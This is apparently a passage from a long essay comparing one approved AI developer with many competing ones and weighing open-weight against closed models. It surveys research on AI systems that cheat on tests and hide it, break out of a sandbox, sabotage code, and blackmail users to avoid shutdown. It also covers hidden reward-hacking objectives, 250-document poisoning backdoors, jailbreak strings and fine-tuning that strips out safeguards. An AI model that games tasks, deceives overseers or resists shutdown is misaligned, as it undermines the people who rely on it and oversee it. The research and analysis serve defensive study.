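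Buterin's best answer is that the switch would not stay useful for long. He expects that a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer could do five years earlier. He wants the pause only to gain time to build defenses that would still work then. Andreessen dismisses the fear of rogue AI and sees no need for the extra time, so for him even a small risk of abuse is too much.

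## Is misalignment likelier to be caught with one developer or many?

Centralized control of AI would not be worthwhile if it made AI no safer, even if nobody could seize the controlling authority. One way to judge how much safer it can make AI is to compare its most extreme version, a single approved developer, with several competing developers. This section considers only whether someone would notice that a system is misaligned and stop it before it does serious harm. It does not cover the separate danger that the leaders of a single project might use it to stage a coup.

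The fullest comparison is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough research note by Hadshar and Davidson on whether Western frontier labs should merge. They also co-wrote the report on AI-enabled coups.

### What one developer could do better

A lab that expects a rival to release an equally good model next month will lose its lead if it spends two months on safety tests. A single developer has no such rival, at least in its own country, so it can take its time. It could also bring together safety researchers who now work for competing companies and keep some of their results from one another. Fewer groups would also be attempting alignment, which any of them might get wrong.

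Forethought thinks the gain would be smaller than this suggests. Teams inside one project can race each other, and a government could regulate the race between companies without merging them. A Western merger might also lead China to speed up and merge its own labs. Pooling everyone's chips could give the United States a bigger lead, and so more time to test. But if politicians had set up the project to beat China, they would find it hard to halt it at the crucial moment.

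Model weights would probably be harder to steal from a single project, because it would have fewer systems to secure and the government would help secure them. But it would also attract more determined thieves, and Forethought can't tell which effect is larger. Theft matters for misalignment because a thief who copies the weights becomes another developer, and probably a less careful one.

### What rivals could do better

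People who test their own model look mainly for the faults they have thought of. A rival's researchers are more likely to look for others. If two companies' models behave very differently on the same test, the worse behavior is probably avoidable. Rivals may also gain from embarrassing each other. Forethought suggests that companies might scrutinize competitors' systems, publish safety research to look more responsible, and build safer models if customers want them and can tell the difference. That last condition is hard to meet because customers will notice a model that lies to them about a refund, but not one that would behave differently if it had a chance to escape.

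There is a little evidence that competition can raise standards. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) is very critical of Anthropic but accepts that the company has probably improved some competitors' safety practices.

Employees who find a fault also have more freedom when there are several employers. A researcher who resigns from one lab over safety can describe the problem in public and still find work in the field. The physicist Joseph Rotblat had less freedom when he left the Manhattan Project in 1944 after deciding that Germany was unlikely to build an atomic bomb. He had to keep his reasons from his colleagues, and the work went on without him. A single AI project would probably be just as secretive if its government saw AI as a weapon.

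But rivals don't reliably expose each other. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cleaned the exhaust properly only during them, much like a misaligned AI that behaves well when it thinks someone is watching. Competitors had the engineers to discover this and a good reason to look. Yet regulators found the software because of road tests by West Virginia University researchers working for a nonprofit. Fiat Chrysler and Daimler later paid large settlements over similar accusations. If most companies in an industry share a fault, none of them has much reason to draw attention to it.

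### Five chances to find a flaw and five to make a mistake

Suppose five developers' models share a dangerous flaw, and each developer has an independent 30% chance of finding it before release. The chance that all five miss it is 0.7<sup>5</sup>, or about 17%, so the chance that at least one finds it is about 83%, compared with 30% for a single developer of the same skill. In general, if each of N developers has an independent chance q of finding the flaw, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − q)<sup>N</sup>. This is the same formula as for the risk of capture over T years, with N in place of T.

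By the same formula, having more developers makes the release of a dangerous system more likely. If each of the five has an independent 10% chance of releasing one, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 41%, compared with 10% for a single developer.

Nobody can simply subtract one of these figures from the other, because finding a flaw prevents harm only if the finder warns the other developers and they listen. Suppose that any developer who finds the shared flaw holds back its own model and warns the rest, and that a developer who neither finds the flaw nor heeds a warning goes ahead:

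| Arrangement | Chance that someone releases the flawed system |
|---|---|
| One developer with a 30% chance of finding the flaw | 70% |
| One developer with a 60% chance, thanks to more time and talent | 40% |
| Five developers at 30% each, who always heed a warning | 17% |
| Five at 30% each, who each heed a warning nine times in ten | 40% |
| Five at 30% each, who never heed a rival's warning | 99.8% |

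With these numbers, five rivals do better than one equally skilled developer only if each would heed a warning more than about 72% of the time. That seems a lot to expect, since a company might reasonably doubt a competitor who tells it to stop selling its best product, especially if its own tests have found nothing. A warning from an outside body would be easier to believe, and the law could make ignoring it expensive. The table also favors the single developer by assuming that it always acts on what it finds, which a government project under pressure to beat China might not do.

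### The unilateralist's curse

Developers can ignore a warning without being greedy or reckless. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone, and each wants to take it only if it would do more good than harm. The members judge this separately and make honest mistakes in both directions. A harmful action still goes ahead if just one of them overestimates its benefits enough. The most optimistic member therefore decides for the whole group, and the larger the group, the more optimistic that member is likely to be.

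In Bostrom and colleagues' model, V is the true value of the action, and each member's estimate is V plus a random error. When V is negative, a member wrongly acts if the error makes the estimate positive. The chance that at least one member wrongly acts follows the same formula as before. The errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so if V is −1, each member wrongly acts about 16% of the time. At least one member does so about half the time in a group of four, and about 58% of the time in a group of five.

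One of the paper's examples is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. Many people could have released them in the mid-nineteenth century, and Thomas Austin, who thought a few would do little harm, imported a dozen or two in 1859. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

A bigger group's average estimate tends to be more accurate, but its highest estimate is further from the truth. Five labs could therefore be safer than one if they pooled their evidence and acted on their average judgment, but might be more dangerous if each decided alone. Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could each act alone become less willing to do so. They might share their evidence, demand a higher estimated benefit before acting, or hold a vote and accept the result. If each of the five labs has a 10% chance of wrongly favoring release, and their mistakes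 are independent, a majority will wrongly favor it less than 1% of the time.

However, the model assumes that everyone is trying to serve the common good, but a company voting on a competitor's product would have an obvious reason to vote no. Giving every lab a veto would reverse the curse, so that too many good AI models were blocked. If each of the five labs independently objected to 10% of good models, together they would block 41% of them. Someone would also have to enforce the vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that national laws may only shift the problem from labs to countries, since the country with the most favorable view of an action is the most likely to allow it.

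*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on a concession in Bostrom and colleagues' original paper that history doesn't clearly support conformity, since mavericks and dissidents who ignored their peers have done a great deal of good. Bostrom and colleagues say that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past institutions discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse may have offset that pressure.

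For AI, the objection seems to defend exposing faults much better than it defends releasing models. Most people with access to the Pentagon Papers presumably thought Daniel Ellsberg should not leak them, and he did so anyway. Similarly, if fifty employees know about a dangerous flaw, only one has to speak up. A mistaken warning usually costs some money and causes a delay, but the release of a system that escapes human control may be impossible to undo.

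### When everyone makes the same mistake

The 83% and 41% figures both assume that developers' mistakes are independent, which they surely aren't. Frontier labs train their models on much of the same internet text, read the same papers and hire each other's staff. Suppose the methods everyone uses can't detect half of all dangerous flaws, and each lab independently has a 60% chance of catching any flaw in the other half. Each lab still catches 30% of flaws, but the chance that at least one of the five catches a given flaw falls from 83% to 49%, and adding more labs can't raise it above 50%.

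Shared mistakes also reduce the chance that at least one lab releases something dangerous. If the labs' mistakes overlapped completely, that chance would fall from 41% to 10%. But whenever one lab released a dangerous system, all five would do so at once.

There is good evidence that rival developers' models share faults. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute found that all five frontier models it tested on hacking tasks had cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of the same research, gives cheating rates from 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Cheating included searching the internet for a ready-made answer and attacking computers that were not part of the exercise. In one case a configuration error had made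 the task impossible, and the model kept trying until it ran code that contacted internet services outside the institute's systems and set off a security alert.

The institute found that neither questioning the models nor reading their written reasoning caught all the cheating. If every lab relies on these two methods, the labs will tend to miss the same cases.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes similar problems outside hacking, including frontier models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud. The researchers came from Anthropic, the British institute and other organizations, and their 2025 findings covered models from across the industry, including Anthropic's own. Those earlier experiments included scenarios in which a model would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. So competing companies' models can develop the same faults, and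 people who work for one of those companies can still find and publish them.

### What rivals and outsiders have found

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI (2025) found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were very good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. They resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. On tests of whether models make up facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's models answered more often but made up more. On tests of scheming, where a model might deceive people to get its way, o3 and Sonnet 4 did best, and Opus 4 did worse when it reasoned before answering.

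Anthropic's tests found no model that appeared seriously misaligned, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). OpenAI's o3 behaved best, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more often willing to help with misuse, such as making drugs. VentureBeat cites Anthropic's view that no single team can explore every useful idea for a test, and this is probably the best reason to repeat the joint tests.

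This is only modest evidence that rivals make good inspectors. OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched problems it was already working on, though it also valued the less conventional scenarios, such as those about whistleblowing. Both companies tested models already in public use, so the tests could not have prevented a release, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 before the results came out. Some of OpenAI's tests replayed conversations that people had designed to fool particular models, so they could easily miss weaknesses peculiar to Claude. Both companies also had to agree to the exercise.

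Outside testers can compare many more models. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often 20 models cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the test material private so that it stays out of training data. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), notes that models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places.

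The worst rate is nearly 80 times the best, so the labs differ enough for comparing them to be useful. If the only approved developer had built Gemini 3.8 Flash, its engineers might have thought that cheating in most runs was unavoidable. But a world with many developers gets the worst models on the list as well as the best. The rates of Google's two models differ almost eightfold, so a single developer could also learn a lot by training models in different ways and comparing them.

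Cheating on an ordinary task is far less serious than trying to escape human control, but the two may be related. Cawley (2026) argues as much in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. InternetUA mentions an August 2026 study by Anthropic in which models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

In October 2026, outside testers led OpenAI to extend the monitoring of its own AI systems. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions was very low but not fully negligible, and they published an independent review by the evaluation group METR alongside this conclusion. Outside testers don't need to build frontier models themselves, so in principle they could inspect a single project just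 as well. But a single project would lose less by refusing them, because its customers would have nowhere else to go. Forethought also expects that fewer people outside the project would have the expertise to find its mistakes.

### Separating testing from release

Forethought calls it "very unclear" whether centralizing would be good or bad, but guesses it would be bad on balance because it would concentrate power. It doesn't expect centralizing to reduce the risk of AI takeover much, partly because the race with China would probably intensify. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, but accept that the risk from misalignment or the spread of world-ending technology could be large enough to change the answer.

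They also suggest designs between one project and many. Several companies could build and test models but would need a central body's approval before training a much more capable one. This would keep five chances of finding a flaw while removing most of the extra chances of a bad release, as long as the central body listened to warnings. It would also create the kind of licensing power that, in Stigler's theory, industries tend to capture. Alternatively, a single project could do only the initial training and safety testing, then share models nearly as good as its best with private companies that would adapt and sell them. Those companies would have the skill to find faults in these models, but by then the project would already have built something more capable.

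### Plan C

In late 2026 Alexander and Buterin argued about whether a careful company could get some of the benefits of being the only developer by winning the race. Alexander began the exchange with *Against SURA*, where SURA is his abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". His definition, quoted in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), covers the views that safety-minded companies must stop building dangerous AI even if others carry on, that their employees should quit, and that a safety-minded country should restrict AI on its own.

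Alexander would prefer a global pause, but he thinks it probably won't happen. His fallback is Plan C, in which careful companies build a lead and then use it to align their AI. He fears that if the careful companies stop instead, the careless ones will be ahead when it matters most.

In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin appeals to a principle that Alexander himself defended in the 2010s, that people should prefer "asymmetric weapons", which work better for whoever is right. Logical debate is one, because true claims usually have better evidence. Violence works equally well for anyone strong enough to use it. Buterin puts racing for a lead in the same category, because people on every side of a conflict tend to think they are the good guys. He says he has only medium confidence in all this.

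Buterin's moral point also has a practical side because of the unilateralist's curse. If every lab that trusts its own safety work ought to race, the lab that most overrates its safety work has the strongest reason to race, though it might have stopped if it had judged itself more accurately.

Alexander replied that if governments won't agree to a pause, he would want one among the most careful companies. But he doesn't think the better side should surrender if that fails too. He wouldn't ask Ukraine to lay down its arms on the grounds that war is evil, or one country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. Pace prefers analogies in which the better side is also a threat to everyone. In one, drug cartels plan to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens builds an army to overthrow it first, promising to restore democracy afterward. Pace asks whether the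 government should reward these citizens or arrest them.

Which analogies fit depends mostly on how much safer the careful company's AI would be. Suppose a global pause would leave a 5% risk of catastrophe, and a careless company would bring a 50% risk if it won the race. If the careful company quits, there is a 20% chance of a pause, and otherwise the careless company wins. If it stays, the chance of a pause falls to 10%, and otherwise the careful company wins. Quitting leaves a total risk of 41%. If the careful company's own AI carries a 20% risk, staying leaves a total risk of 18.5%, which would be a very good reason to stay. But if its AI carries a 45% risk, staying also leaves a total risk of 41%.

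Gray Swan's results slightly support Alexander, because the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheated much less than most of the others. But the results are poor evidence about how a superintelligence would behave, and Plan C also needs a lead long enough to do the safety work. CA23 thinks Anthropic is following a very similar strategy and expects the lead to be less than a month. A lab with a 10% chance each week of finding a fatal flaw would have a 34% chance of finding it in four weeks and a better than 99% chance in a year. A single approved developer might have a year, but the winner of a close race probably wouldn't.

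Irving (2026) objects in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that Alexander attacked a weak version of stopping. In Irving's version, a lab announces that it has stopped work on more capable models, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if nobody else pauses. The lab can define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating terms with rivals. Irving also doubts that companies would be more willing to promise a pause that depends on others pausing, because they would then have to act on ambiguous evidence about what the others were doing. Mowshowitz expects that reasonable forms of SURA would, if anything, help Plan C, though he isn't sure. A lab with a lead of only a few weeks would have little time to see whether anyone was following, so a pause like Irving's would be much safer to try well before AI became dangerous.

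## Do open models become safer because many people inspect them?

Outsiders who test a closed model can usually do little more than talk to it. Open-source advocates think inspection would work much better if anyone could download a model and study its internals. They borrow this argument from ordinary software, where programmers have debated it since the 1990s.

### Many eyes

Anyone may read, change and share the source code of open-source software, which is the set of instructions its programmers wrote. The best-known example is Linux, an operating system started by Linus Torvalds in 1991 that now runs most of the internet's servers. In *Release Early, Release Often*, a chapter of *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, the programmer Eric Raymond tried to explain why Linux was so reliable even though Torvalds sometimes published an unfinished new version more than once a day. His explanation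 was that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", which he called Linus's Law.

Raymond argued that a bug that baffles one programmer may be obvious to another who has different tools or uses the program differently, so a bigger crowd is more likely to include the right person. The people who send in fixes are also self-selected, since they cared enough to learn how the program works and try to repair it. They can work in parallel because each needs to talk only to the coordinating developer, not to all the others. Torvalds corrected Raymond on one detail, saying that the person who finds a problem usually isn't the one who understands it, and that finding it is harder.

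Security engineers had an older reason to favor openness. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An army can change a key in minutes, but it can't easily replace a whole system. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder applied this to computers in 1975, in a passage that Shostack quotes in *Friday Star Wars*. They wrote that if protection depends only on keys, many reviewers can examine the design without weakening it.

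Public review can work very well. SIKE was a candidate in the American government's public competition to find encryption that quantum computers could not break. Experts had studied it for years before two researchers in Belgium published an attack in July 2022 that broke it in about an hour on a single processor core. The government had not yet adopted SIKE. Jeffries argues in *It's Time to Fight for Open Source Again* that open AI will become safer in the same way, because so many people can look for its flaws. He thinks hiding a model behind a company's service gives almost no protection unless there are many other defenses.

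The argument needs five things to happen:

1. The code is readable.
2. Someone capable reads it.
3. Whoever finds a fault reports it instead of exploiting it.
4. Somebody writes a fix.
5. Users install the fix.

If each step independently worked 90% of the time, the whole chain would work only 59% of the time.

### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a free library of code that many websites use to encrypt their connections. At the end of 2011 its developers added a "heartbeat", which lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message along with its length, and the other sends the same message back. But OpenSSL did not check that the stated length was correct. An attacker could send one word, claim that it was about 64,000 characters long, and get back the word plus whatever came next in the server's memory, possibly including passwords and encryption keys.

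The Heartbleed bug stayed in OpenSSL's public code for more than two years. Schneier writes in *The Human Side of Heartbleed* that an unpaid graduate student made the mistake and a consultant approved it. He adds that thousands of large companies used OpenSSL, but none reviewed the code after its release. Each could assume that somebody else had. Neel Mehta of Google found the flaw in March 2014, and Codenomicon, a security firm, found it independently 12 days later.

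The public announcement came on April 7. Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues estimated in *The Matter of Heartbleed* that 24–55% of popular encrypted websites had been vulnerable. They found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw before the announcement, but attacks began within a day of it. Within 24 hours, only five of the 100 most popular sites still lacked the fix. *The Heartbleed Bug*, a public website about the flaw, explained that many other users had to wait for the makers of their software and devices to adopt the fix.

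Almost two months later, 3% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular remained vulnerable. Sites that installed the fix also needed to replace their secret keys, because an attacker might already have copied them. Only 10% of the sites that were still vulnerable after two days replaced their certificates, the files that confirm a key belongs to a site, within the next month. Of those, 14% kept the old key, so the new certificate didn't protect them if that key had been stolen. In a controlled experiment, Durumeric and colleagues contacted the operators of servers that were still exposed, which raised the rate of patching by 47%.

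Anyone could read OpenSSL's code, but few people did. Someone usually has to pay for the reading, as the title of Coding Horror's *Given Enough Money, All Bugs Are Shallow* suggests. After Heartbleed, a group of technology companies paid for two of OpenSSL's developers to work on it full time.

### The xz backdoor

Heartbleed was an accident, but ten years later someone deliberately planted a flaw in xz Utils, a set of compression tools included in most versions of Linux and maintained mainly by one volunteer. From 2021, a contributor called "Jia Tan" did useful work on the project, while other accounts, probably run by the same people, pressed the volunteer to share control. Jia Tan eventually gained the authority to publish new versions and, in February 2024, added a backdoor through xz Utils to SSH, the standard way to log in to a remote server. It would have let whoever held a secret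 key run commands on affected machines.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test system were using too much processing power. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), he reported that a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the delay to xz and published his findings on March 29, about a month after the backdoor's release. By then, few versions of Linux other than test versions included the backdoor.

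Someone who read the public code would probably have missed the backdoor. One essential piece was only in the packaged files that Jia Tan released, not in the public repository where reviewers normally look. Most of the malicious code was in the repository, but disguised as compressed test files. Freund, who wrote that he was not a security researcher, found the backdoor through a symptom that a user of closed software might also have noticed. Openness helped him more afterward, because he could trace the problem from one project into another and publish what he found without asking anyone. Within hours, others were going back to an older version.

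Openness also let a stranger take over an important project without showing identification. But companies that keep their code secret have suffered similar attacks. In 2020 Russian hackers put a backdoor into updates of SolarWinds' closed network software. About 18,000 customers installed it, and a security company discovered it only after many months. Open software does fairly well in this comparison, though largely because one engineer investigated a half-second delay. Nobody knows how many backdoors remain undiscovered in either kind of software.

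### Open and closed software compared

A few famous cases can't show which kind of software is safer in general. Schryen (2011), in *Is Open Source Security a Myth?*, compared 17 widely used programs and found no significant difference between open and closed ones in how flaws came to light or how developers patched them. His counts for four types of program vary a great deal:

| Type of program | Closed program: published flaws | Open program: published flaws |
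|---|---|---|
| Web server | IIS 5: 83, one every 41 days | Apache 2: 80, one every 41 days |
| Browser | Internet Explorer 7: 74, one every 13 days | Firefox 2: 167, one every 5 days |
| Email | Outlook Express 6: 23, one every 121 days | Thunderbird 1: 110, one every 14 days |
| Office software | Microsoft Office 2003: 99, one every 19 days | OpenOffice 2: 19, one every 63 days |

Schryen warns against ranking programs by the number of flaws found in them, because a high count may mean either that a program is bad or that many people looked hard. Schryen and Rich (2010) concluded that the severity of flaws depended on the type of program and patching on the developers' policy, while the choice between open and closed development seemed to matter little. Sridhar, Altinkemer and Rees (2005), in *Software Vulnerabilities*, found that open-source operating systems were only slightly quicker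 to release patches. Schryen also cites research on OpenBSD, an open operating system, where flaws present from the beginning typically lasted at least 2.6 years.

Attackers can read open code too, and they can study each published fix to find the flaw it repairs, sometimes before users have received the fix. LinuxInsider reported on research by Sam Ransbotham, who analyzed 400 million alerts from the security systems of 960 organizations over two years. He found that attackers exploited flaws in open-source software about three days sooner, and more often, than flaws in closed-source software. On the mailing list Dailydave, dave (2010) objected that one widely exploited bug in WordPress, a program for running websites, could have skewed the result.

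These comparisons suggest that publishing code doesn't by itself make software much safer or much more dangerous. However, they are old, and AI now does much of the code reading for both attackers and defenders. The finding still somewhat helps open-source advocates, because many people once assumed that publishing the code of critical systems would be reckless.

### Reading a model

An open-weight model is much less open than open-source software such as Linux or OpenSSL. A programmer reading OpenSSL's code can notice a missing length check, but DeepSeek's R1 consists of 671 billion numbers, and nobody can read through them to find the ones that cause deceptive answers. A reader could learn more from the training data and training code, but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that developers often keep these secret even when they call a model open.

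People can learn a lot from a model's weights without reading them like code. Interpretability researchers record the activity inside a model as it runs, look for patterns that go with a certain behavior, and alter those patterns to see what changes. They can't do this through an ordinary chat service.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a test of how much access to a model's weights helps people inspect it. The researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden aim, exploiting errors in the system that scored its answers, and asked four teams to discover that aim. The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed. Four teams is a very small sample, and the training data, which people who download a model usually don't get, helped a great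 deal. But the experiment is good evidence that serious inspection requires more than conversing with a model.

Open weights have already led to useful findings about misalignment. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a model to write insecure code could make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, for example by recommending that AI enslave humanity. They saw this in OpenAI's closed GPT-4o and, less strongly, in open models. That June, Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues looked inside Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and found a single pattern of activity that accounted for much of the effect. Suppressing this pattern greatly reduced the bad behavior, even in copies trained on different harmful data. OpenAI's researchers published similar work on GPT-4o in the same month, so the discovery didn't require open weights, but outsiders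 could repeat only the work on Qwen.

Outsiders have also found faults in particular models. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported tests of R1, run without the filters in DeepSeek's own service. R1 normally wrote code with security holes 19% of the time, but the rate rose to 27% when CrowdStrike said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was probably an unintended effect of training the model to follow the Chinese government's political line. Someone doing an ordinary code review would have been unlikely to test for it.

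A deliberate backdoor would be harder to find. In October 2025 researchers from Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that 250 planted documents could give a model a hidden trigger. The number stayed about the same across model sizes up to 13 billion weights. Their trigger only made the model produce gibberish, but someone might hide one more useful to an attacker, much as Jia Tan hid code among test files. Microsoft researchers published a scanner for such triggers in February 2026. It needs the model's files, so outsiders can't use it on closed models, and it works best when the trigger always produces the same output.

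People also have to choose which models to inspect. Gomes notes that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, many of them adapted from other models. Researchers examine the best-known ones closely, but a hospital or small company may use one that nobody has inspected since it was retrained.

### Who installs the fix?

Outsiders sometimes find faults in open models that the developers then correct. In January 2025 the start-up Unsloth found several bugs in Phi-4, an open-weight model that Microsoft had just released, and Microsoft adopted its fixes. This was an example of Linus's Law as Raymond described it. But the bugs were in the settings that control how text enters and leaves the model, which a person can read. Correcting a fault in the weights themselves requires further training, which may change the model's behavior in other ways.

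The last step, getting users to install the fix, depends on whom the fault hurts. If a model writes insecure code, its users are the victims and will usually want a better version. Even so, some may not install it quickly. Some website owners still hadn't fixed Heartbleed after two months, though they had every reason to. But if the fault is that the model will help someone build a weapon or carry out an attack, the fix would have to be installed by the attacker, who has no reason to do it.

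The developer can't force a change either, since nobody can recall the copies. Özcan and colleagues point out that licenses are also hard to enforce. Meta's license banned military use of its models, but the Chinese military allegedly used them anyway. Further training can remove a model's safeguards, and users can weaken them by accident when they adapt a model to a new task. Standard tests often fail to detect these changes.

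A closed model has the same weakness if customers can retrain it, as the experiment Gomes describes showed, but its developer can monitor how they use the service, close an account or stop offering retraining. The developer can also fix the model for all its users at once. In 2023, for example, Andy Zou and colleagues used open-weight models to generate strings of text that made chatbots ignore their safety training, and the same strings often worked on closed models. The companies could block the published strings on their own services, though not every variation. In this case open weights helped make closed models somewhat safer, but people who had downloaded a model had to add the protection themselves.

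Kerckhoffs's principle also fits models less well than Jeffries assumes. A cipher can stay secure when the enemy knows its design because the secret is in a separate key that the owner can change. A model that can explain how to make a dangerous virus has no separate key. The dangerous knowledge is in the weights, so publishing them gives all of it to attackers. The principle does apply to publishing the method used to train the model to refuse, since good safety training should work even when attackers know how it was done.

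Inspection by many people helps most with faults that users want fixed, including many kinds of misalignment. It helps much less against deliberate misuse, where finding a fault may be more useful to attackers than to anyone else.

### Safeguards meant to survive release

A developer could avoid some of this problem by keeping the dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered out text that might help someone make biological weapons, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the rest. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the kind of text they had removed, over up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this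 more than ten times better than models with safeguards added after the main training, and they were no worse at unrelated tasks.

This result is encouraging, but it has two important limits. The models could still use dangerous information if someone gave it to them, for instance through a search tool, so filtering protects much less when the information is easy to find. The models were also small. A much more capable one might work out some of what the filter removed, and an attacker with more text and computing power could train the rest back in. Filtering also probably works better for biology than for hacking, because a developer can leave out papers about certain viruses but can't easily teach a model to write good software without teaching it how software fails.

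Methods that add protection later have done worse. Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) trains a model to withstand attempts to remove its safeguards. It held up well in its inventors' tests, but Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found in late 2024 that fairly small changes to the attack could defeat it. Özcan and colleagues also describe "machine unlearning", which tries to erase particular knowledge from a finished model, and Deep-Lock, which encrypts the weights so that only people with a key can modify them. This key would be something like Kerckhoffs's, though one authorized user could leak the unlocked version of the model. Özcan and colleagues consider all these methods promising but at an early stage.

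Even without a lasting safeguard, a developer can test how dangerous a model could become before releasing it. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained a version to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. This version did worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model, which OpenAI had judged to be below its threshold for high risk. In biology, it was at most slightly more capable than existing open models. This is a much better test than asking the released model whether it will help with a weapon, because a serious attacker would remove the refusals first. It works only if the developer tries as hard as attackers will, and attackers will have years to improve their methods.

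### Tiered release

A developer can give different people different kinds of access, rather than publishing everything or nothing. OpenAI tried a simple version of this with GPT-2 in 2019. It released a small model in February and larger ones over the following months while watching for misuse, then published the full model in November.

Özcan and colleagues propose something more systematic, in which a model's openness depends on how safe its developer can show it to be:

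- Most models would remain open to everyone, because they add little risk.
- If a model passed a danger threshold but was valuable to science, approved researchers could download it. Biomedical databases such as the UK Biobank already share sensitive data in this way.
- Other researchers could use a "sandbox", where they run experiments on a model without ever holding its weights.
- Some models might be too dangerous for any open tier.

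Public AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds and tests with specialists in fields such as biology. Gomes argues that more people could be audited if they used monitored services with subsidized access than under an outright ban, which pushes them toward hidden or foreign suppliers.

Downloads for approved researchers are the weakest part of this. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA models to researchers who applied, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. If 1,000 people hold a file and each has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year, there is a 63% chance that at least one will leak it that year. A sandbox is much safer because users never have the file, but the developer or its host decides which experiments they can run and can see what they are doing.

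Every developer of a similarly capable model would also have to follow the rules. In 2025 Anthropic judged that its closed Claude Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. By July, according to Özcan and colleagues, DeepSeek's updated R1, which anyone could download, had higher combined scores than Opus 4 on standard tests. Those tests don't measure weapons knowledge directly, so R1 may not have been as dangerous. But one company's caution achieves little if another publishes an equivalent model a few weeks later, and binding both would require an authority that American and Chinese companies obeyed.

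Decentralists might object that whoever sets the thresholds decides who may have powerful AI. This is a real power, though much narrower than deciding who may build AI at all, and a developer could share some of it by letting several independent institutes approve researchers. For inspection alone, a few hundred well-equipped people would probably find most of what a few million downloaders would. Two professional teams found Heartbleed after everyone else had missed it. But a program for approved security researchers would have had no obvious reason to admit Freund, so a sandbox should also accept people who have noticed something odd but have no credentials in the field.

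## How is distributed defense supposed to work?

A model can help someone do harm even if thousands of people have inspected it, so decentralists put much of their hope in protecting potential victims. If buildings have clean air and software has few security flaws, an attacker with a powerful AI can do less damage, and nobody has to decide in advance who may have one. Buterin, who has worked out this program in the most detail, thinks it would protect freedom as well as lives.

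### Islands, mountains and steppes

Buterin claims that easily defended places tend to have freer governments. Besides Switzerland, he cites Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia, where many people long lived outside any state. He also contrasts seafaring powers such as Britain, which he considers more open and democratic, with the Mongolian steppe, where people had to conquer or be conquered.

The best statistical support comes from research on harbors. In *The Deep Roots of Modern Democracy*, Gerring, Apfeld and colleagues estimated which coastlines were naturally suited to ports. They found that distance from a natural harbor accounts for about a third of the variation in democracy in the modern era, though the effect has weakened in recent decades. One of their explanations, close to Buterin's, is that countries with harbors relied more on navies and less on standing armies, which a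 ruler can more easily turn on his own people. But *Harbors and Democracy* also gives three others: development, mobility and the spread of ideas. These depend on a place being easy to reach rather than hard to invade.

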